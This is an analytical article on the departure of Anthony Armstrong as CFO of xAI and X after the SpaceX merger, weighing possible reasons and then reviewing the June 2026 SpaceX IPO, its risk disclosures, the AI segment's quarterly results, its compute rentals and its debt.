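People from Musk's other companies made some of the changes. The Financial Times reported in March that Musk had brought in "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla to audit xAI, and that they had dismissed several employees whose work they considered inadequate (The Sun Daily, *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters*, 2026). By the time of Nicolls's reorganisation in April, other SpaceX managers were also running parts of xAI. Daniel Dueri, a director of software engineering, was to lead computing infrastructure, and Matt Monson, who directed Starlink's software, was to lead data.

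Still, most of the reported reasons for these exits concern engineering. Musk was unhappy with xAI's coding products. Nicolls told staff in a memo that the company was "clearly behind" its competitors and was using its training computers very inefficiently. Futurism reported that insiders had told the Financial Times people were also quitting because of burnout. Researchers could move to a rival laboratory or start their own company, as Kosic and Babuschkin did. These reasons need not apply to a finance chief, who did not write the code and was in a different job market.

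Musk's remark about rebuilding xAI does not obviously apply to Armstrong either. Musk was criticising how the company had been built since 2023, and Armstrong had arrived in October 2025 as Musk's own choice. The jobs that Nicolls filled in April were all technical. The Information described a wave of senior exits, which shows that Armstrong left at the same time as many others, but not that he left for the same reason.

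The upheaval seems to have gone beyond the engineers. Business Insider reported that xAI cut several members of its recruiting team that spring. Nordeen, who left less than two weeks before Armstrong's exit became known, had been valued mainly as Musk's "right-hand operator", so being close to Musk evidently did not guarantee anyone a place at the merged company.

Changing finance chiefs would also have fit how SpaceX was now running xAI. A divisional CFO works mainly with the head of the business and the parent's CFO. By the end of April these were Nicolls and Johnsen, both long-standing SpaceX executives with good reason to prefer a finance chief they already knew. It is unclear whether Nicolls took charge before Armstrong left, so he may have had no part in the decision.

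### Armstrong's own choice, or a temporary job

Armstrong's earlier jobs for Musk were short and intense. He advised on the Twitter purchase until it closed and spent about three months at OPM. xAI could have been another such job, ending once the company had enough money and SpaceX had dealt with its debts. Armstrong has held longer jobs, including about nine years at Morgan Stanley, but merger bankers there move from one deal to the next.

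Reports of Armstrong's appointment did not describe the post as temporary, and Bloomberg mentioned no interim title or fixed term. *xAI hires former Morgan Stanley banker Anthony Armstrong as CFO* (Iyer, 2025) notes that he had worked with xAI for several weeks before getting the title. Companies that need a stopgap usually appoint one at once and then look for a permanent candidate. xAI seems to have tried Armstrong out before giving him the job, which suggests that both sides expected it to last.

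The merger gave Armstrong good reason to change his plans, but executives who leave by choice often say so. Banki wrote a friendly farewell post within days of the news about his successor, and Ba thanked Musk publicly. Armstrong does not appear to have posted anything similar. None of the reports of his exit named a new employer, though after a long career in investment banking he may not have needed one soon.

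The main argument against a voluntary exit is that the IPO was approaching. Armstrong, who had spent decades as a banker on large transactions, left just before the largest share sale ever, on which his old employer was a lead adviser. Most people in his position would have wanted to see it through. This argument is much weaker if Johnsen had given him no part in the IPO, in which case his reason for leaving voluntarily would again have been the smaller job.

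### A dispute

No published report describes a quarrel between Armstrong and Musk, Johnsen or anyone else at the companies. The idea that there was one comes mostly from the Financial Times' report that Armstrong's predecessor, Liberatore, left after clashes with Musk's inner circle. eWeek's *Musk Names Ex-Morgan Stanley Banker as xAI CFO* (2025) and Particle.news' *Musk Taps Anthony Armstrong as xAI CFO With Oversight of X's Finances* also mention those clashes, but both retell the Financial Times story, which remains the only source for them.

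Armstrong had things to argue about, since xAI had missed its forecasts, spending on data centres had tripled, and X's advertising revenue had fallen. But any CFO of a company growing this fast will have similar disagreements, and most do not end in a resignation.

The lack of reports of a dispute is some evidence that there wasn't one, because disputes at Musk's companies often reach the press. Liberatore left in late July 2025, The Information reported his exit on 3 September, and the reasons came out in October, a little over two months after his departure, when the Financial Times wrote about his replacement. Almost eight months have now passed since Armstrong's exit, and journalists have examined SpaceX far more closely in that time because of the IPO. A loud quarrel would probably have surfaced by now, but a private disagreement between two or three people might never become public,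 especially if Armstrong signed a confidentiality agreement when he left, as senior executives often do.

Nothing in the public record suggests that Armstrong left over a dispute about the accounts. That would have been the most serious possible reason, since SpaceX was about to sell shares based on those accounts.

### How short was six months?

Armstrong stayed about twice as long as Liberatore, but not as long as other senior executives at xAI and X whose dates are known. The table also includes the finance chiefs of Musk's two larger companies.

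| Executive | Post | Time in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Liberatore | CFO, xAI | about 3 months |
| Anthony Armstrong | CFO, xAI and X | about 6 months |
| Mahmoud Reza Banki | CFO, X | about 11 months |
| Robert Keele | General counsel, xAI | about a year |
| Linda Yaccarino | Chief executive, X | about 2 years |
| Zach Kirkhorn | CFO, Tesla | 4 years |
| Bret Johnsen | CFO, SpaceX | 15 years by June 2026, and still in the post |

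Some of Musk's finance chiefs have stayed for years. Kirkhorn had worked at Tesla for 13 years in total when he left, and Johnsen has stayed longer than nearly everyone else. Both worked at older companies with settled businesses, whereas xAI and X went through two mergers in less than a year.

A rough calculation suggests that the two short stays at xAI are fairly unusual even by the standards of Musk's companies, and would be very rare at a typical large technology company. Estrada (2025) cited turnover of 44% for Musk's direct reports at Tesla and about 9% at other large technology companies. If these are yearly rates and people are equally likely to leave at any time, about a quarter of executives at the Tesla rate would leave within six months, and two in a row would do so about one time in 16. At the lower rate, two in a row would do so about one time in 470.

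That is some evidence that xAI's top finance job was hard to keep, but two cases cannot show why. The calculation also wrongly assumes that the exits were unrelated and the company was stable. Liberatore left an independent start-up that was raising money as fast as it could, while Armstrong left a subsidiary whose parent had taken over the fundraising. Their jobs were rather different despite the shared title, so Liberatore's reasons for leaving are weak evidence of Armstrong's.

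Ordinary turnover could explain Armstrong's exit by itself. At Tesla's rate of executive turnover, roughly one executive in ten would leave in the time that passed between the merger and 9 April. The merger is a more natural explanation than chance, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it caused his exit.

### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible, and several could describe the same events. SpaceX took over the fundraising, which left Armstrong with the accounting and budgets of one division. That work suited a different kind of finance chief, as Cole suggested, and SpaceX's managers were already putting their own people into senior posts at xAI. Armstrong could then have resigned because the job no longer interested him, or Johnsen could have asked him to go. Either would have followed from the merger, and outsiders couldn't tell which happened.

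Two of the explanations conflict with this account. If Musk had hired Armstrong for a fixed period, Armstrong would have left in about April whether or not SpaceX had bought xAI. If he left because of a quarrel over forecasts or spending, the merger might have been only the background to it. A quarrel over the smaller job, however, would fit this account.

Armstrong's separation agreement would be the most useful evidence, because it would show whether he resigned and possibly on what grounds. Many executive contracts contain a "good reason" clause, which lets an executive resign and still collect severance if the employer cuts their duties or places a new superior over them. A payment under such a clause would be strong evidence that he left because his job had shrunk. His original contract would show whether the post had an end date. An internal message from Johnsen or Nicolls might connect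 his exit to the wider reorganisation. The job description for his successor would show whether SpaceX was looking for an accountant.

SpaceX is unlikely to publish any of these. It did not count Armstrong among its executive officers, so it had no obvious duty to file his contract. It also disclosed little about more prominent departures. SOC Investment Group complained in June that the amended IPO document left out the exits of most of xAI's co-founders and Musk's post about rebuilding the company, according to Bloomberg. An explanation is more likely to come from Armstrong himself, or from a court case in which one side has to produce the documents.

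## Who ran the finances afterwards, and did the exit affect the IPO?

Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's CFO, kept overall responsibility for the finances of xAI and X after Armstrong left. xAI does not appear to have announced a successor, and no public account shows who took over the daily work. The IPO went ahead in June, with about the timing and size that the press had reported before the exit, so Armstrong's departure caused no visible disruption. It is harder to tell whether it caused damage out of public view.

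### The succession

There is little evidence on whether xAI replaced Armstrong. CFO Dive asked the company in April whether it had appointed a successor and got no answer. The notes to The Information's May organisation chart do not mention one. The full, subscriber-only chart covers more than 50 executives and may list a successor.

The post may have been filled without an announcement. Armstrong's own appointment became public only because the Financial Times found out about it, and the finance head of a subsidiary attracts less attention than the CFO of an independent company.

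Someone was certainly closing the AI segment's books, because SpaceX published its second-quarter results on 4 August, 35 days after the quarter ended, and its third-quarter results on 20 October, after only 20 days. Johnsen may have moved one of his staff into Armstrong's job, or he may have abolished the post and left the accounts to a controller. Musk did not directly replace Banki or Yaccarino when they left X. But the AI segment now brings in more revenue than Starlink, and a business of that size normally has its own head of finance.

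No new employer seems to have announced hiring Armstrong by early December 2026, almost eight months after the news of his exit. Liberatore, his predecessor, started at OpenAI about seven weeks after leaving xAI. An eight-month gap is not unusual for a senior banker, and Armstrong may be working privately. He could even be advising Musk again, since he had already worked with xAI for several weeks in 2025 before anyone reported it.

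### The share sale compared with the plan

Eight days before Armstrong's exit became known, the press reported that SpaceX was on track to list in June and could seek a valuation of more than $1.75 trillion (Fortune, *SpaceX has filed confidentially for IPO*, 2026). The company could raise up to $75 billion, more than three times the largest previous US IPO, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Satellite Markets' *SpaceX Files Confidential IPO* (2026). Axios dates the confidential filing to 1 April, but the cover of SpaceX's first draft is dated 30 March.

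| | Plan reported on 1 April | Final plan or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start of trading | Around June | 12 June |
| Money raised | Up to $75 billion | About $75 billion, at $135 a share |
| Value of the company | More than $1.75 trillion | Roughly $1.7 trillion at $135 a share (estimate) |

Raising $75 billion at $135 a share meant selling about 555.6 million shares. SpaceX's *EU Prospectus Summary* (2026) fits those figures, since it provides for up to 83,333,333 additional shares, and 15% of 555.6 million is the usual size for an over-allotment option. This option lets the banks sell extra shares if demand is strong. If they sold all of them at $135, SpaceX raised another $11.25 billion, for a total of $86.25 billion.

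The estimate of the company's value starts from the merger, when the group was worth $1.25 trillion, or about $105 a share after adjusting for the later stock split. A price of $135 is 28% higher, and the sale added $75 billion in new money. The result is close to the reported target, and rounding could explain the difference.

The sale was the largest IPO on record, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). Trading began 74 days after the date on the first draft. That draft and a later amendment, SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, name the same company contacts, Johnsen and a colleague, Michael Smith.

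The shares have since held their value. Musk said in October that he planned to give a SpaceX share to every child in America. Gerut valued the gift at about $10.5 billion for 72 million children, which implies a share price of about $146, 8% above $135. The shares had fallen more than 8% in late trading on 4 August, after SpaceX reported capital expenditure billions of dollars above analysts' estimates. Investors clearly cared about the company's AI spending, but nothing suggests that it mattered to them who ran xAI's finance department.

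### Staff and controls in the risk factors

SpaceX's drafts from before and after the news of Armstrong's exit include risk factors, the warnings to investors about what could go wrong. None of the warnings about staff or controls mentions him or his post.

In the draft of 30 March, SpaceX warned that continued staff turnover might hurt morale and make it harder to expand the AI business. The same sentence appears in SpaceX's *S-1/A#1* (2026), the amendment of 1 June. This general warning, which is mainly about engineers, predates the news of 9 April, although Armstrong may already have been leaving when SpaceX wrote it.

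The warning about financial controls is more serious, but it also predates the news. SpaceX wrote in March that it had found deficiencies in its controls, had not yet tested them to the standard required of a listed company, and could not rule out a "material weakness", a flaw that could let a significant error in the accounts go unnoticed. The wording was the same in the second draft, *DRS/A #1* of 7 May, and in June. Companies preparing to list often include warnings like this, and SpaceX's covers the whole group. It does not show that xAI's accounts were wrong, or that Armstrong had managed them badly.

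By 1 June SpaceX had added a warning about integrating xAI that was not in its March or May drafts. It described the AI segment as "recently formed" and still not fully integrated. The company wrote that it had needed to set up a management team for the segment and controls suited to a larger organisation, and that "many of these steps are not yet complete." This is the closest SpaceX came to telling investors that xAI's finance department was unfinished.

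The new passage also lists "leadership turnover" and "employee attrition" among the problems that might arise. Readers could not learn from these terms, or from the passage's general mention of staff changes, that almost the entire leadership had already left.

It is unclear why SpaceX added the warning. SEC staff may have asked for it, or the company's lawyers may have reacted to press coverage of xAI. The SEC usually publishes its correspondence about an IPO document some weeks after finishing its review, and those letters could show the reason. Armstrong's exit was probably at most a small part of it, since the loss of the co-founders was much bigger news.

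SpaceX stated in the June document that none of its key employees had an employment agreement for a specific term. If xAI followed the same practice before the merger, Armstrong is less likely to have left because Musk had hired him for a fixed period, though the two could still have had an informal understanding.

### Why a smooth IPO proves little

The successful IPO rules out some kinds of serious damage from Armstrong's exit. SpaceX's draft of 7 May included first-quarter results, so the finance teams had closed the books within 37 days of the quarter's end and within four weeks of the news of his departure. They could not have done that if his exit had left the AI segment's records in disorder.

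The IPO reflects Johnsen's work more than Armstrong's, since Johnsen led the preparations. Armstrong also left after SpaceX had finished its first draft, so his exit may not have disrupted the IPO even if his work on it was essential.

The price is also a poor measure of the exit's effect, because many larger things influenced it, including the growth of Starlink, the prospects for AI and investors' faith in Musk. If the exit had lowered the price by a tenth of one percent, it would have cost SpaceX about $75 million, but the difference of 13.5 cents a share would have been too small to detect.

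Any harm from a gap in the finance department would also probably appear slowly. For example, if xAI got worse terms on its April lease with Valor because Armstrong was gone, it will pay higher rent for several years. Accounting errors can stay hidden just as long, and SpaceX's managers probably won't publish their first required assessment of financial controls until early 2028.

Likewise, if the IPO had been delayed or priced low, the loss of a divisional CFO would have been one of the less likely of many possible causes.

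### The AI segment's results after March

The AI segment's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than nine times its revenue in the first, Armstrong's last full quarter. SpaceX has renamed the segment "Super Intelligence", but it still includes Grok and X.

| $ million | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI segment revenue | 818 | 2,560 | 7,560 |
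| SpaceX revenue | 4,694 | 7,810 | 14,600 |
| SpaceX operating profit or loss | −1,943 | −143 | 2,790 |
| SpaceX net profit or loss | −4,276 | −541 | 4,400 |
| SpaceX capital expenditure | 10,107 | about 18,000 | 19,600 |

Patra and Kapadia (2026) report in *SpaceX postQ* that AI was already SpaceX's fastest-growing business in the second quarter. In the third quarter, AI revenue passed Starlink's $5.25 billion and beat analysts' forecasts by more than $1 billion.

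The AI segment very probably also made its first operating profit since at least 2023. Gerut puts operating profit at $2.79 billion for the whole group and $2.37 billion for the segment that contains Starlink, which leaves about $420 million for rockets and AI together. The rocket business lost $657 million in 2025 and $662 million in the first quarter, so the AI segment must have made money unless the rocket business swung to a profit of about $420 million or more.

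SpaceX's net profit is a less reliable measure of how the business is doing than its operating profit. Net profit was about $1.6 billion higher, so a large part of it came from investment gains, tax or other items outside normal operations.

Part of the AI segment's growth came from an acquisition. Pearl (2026) reported in *Not ‘Used to Losing’* that SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, on or around 15 August. The third quarter therefore includes about six weeks of Cursor's sales. These cannot explain the jump in the second quarter, when SpaceX did not yet own Cursor.

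The segment still spends far more cash than it takes in. Its capital expenditure was $16.4 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes, more than twice its revenue and more than it spent in all of 2025. If all of that went on servers, depreciation on them would add roughly $700 million to $800 million to costs in every later quarter, though any share spent on buildings would add less because they last longer. Revenue has to keep growing quickly for the segment to stay profitable at that rate of spending.

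### Renting computers to Anthropic and Google

The biggest change in the business since Armstrong left is that SpaceX now rents out much of its computing capacity. xAI built its data centres to train and run Grok. According to SpaceX, at the end of March 2026 they held computers designed to draw about one gigawatt of power, more than three times as much as a year earlier. By 1 June SpaceX had signed agreements to sell unused capacity to Anthropic, whose chatbot competes directly with Grok. SpaceX also acknowledged that downloads and use of the Grok app had fallen at times.

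Renting out idle computers improves the accounts quickly. SpaceX records depreciation on a chip whether or not anyone uses it, and it owes Valor rent on some machines. Renting to a customer adds revenue without adding much to those costs, although SpaceX still pays for power and maintenance. Between the first and third quarters, the combined result for rockets and AI improved by about $3.6 billion while AI revenue rose by $6.7 billion. Rentals were probably the main reason, but the published figures do not separate them from Grok, X and Cursor.

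Anthropic has agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing capacity, according to its SEC filings, as reported in IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). That maximum is about 38 times the AI segment's 2025 revenue, but the amount SpaceX receives each year will depend on how long the agreements run and how much capacity Anthropic takes. Gerut names Google as another customer but gives no value for its contract.

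SpaceX could lose some of its few large computing customers. It warned in June that some buyers of computing capacity might not be generating cash and might need outside investors to meet their obligations. If one of them ran short of money, SpaceX would still have the machines, the depreciation and the lease payments. According to EconoTimes, the analyst Craig Moffett argues that so much construction needs customers outside the technology industry. SpaceX's third-quarter filing does not show how much revenue comes from such customers.

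These results do not show how well Armstrong did his job. He was CFO when xAI bought many of the computers it could later rent out, but Musk and Johnsen probably had more say over how much to build and whom to rent it to. The improvement also does not show that a successor did the job better, because a finance chief who started in May would have inherited the data centres and, very soon, a customer willing to pay for them.

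### The bridge loan

SpaceX has probably repaid the $20 billion bridge loan that replaced xAI's and X's old debts, or is about to. Repayment was due within six months of SpaceX receiving the IPO proceeds. Companies normally receive that money within a few days of the first trade, which puts the deadline in mid-December 2026. The $75 billion from the sale would have been more than enough to cover the loan. However, Gerut's account of the third-quarter results does not mention a repayment, and SpaceX could also have replaced the loan with other borrowing. Repaying the loan ends the guarantees that X and xAI subsidiaries gave for it.

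SpaceX is likely to borrow much more. Melissa Otto of S&P Global told clients before the third-quarter results that analysts expected the company's debt to grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029, Gerut reports. The 2025 figure seems too high, because it matches SpaceX's total liabilities at the end of that year, which include unpaid bills and other obligations as well as loans. The company owed $29.1 billion in principal at the end of March 2026. Even so, reaching $350 billion would take far more borrowing than Armstrong managed at xAI, and Johnsen's department would have to arrange it.
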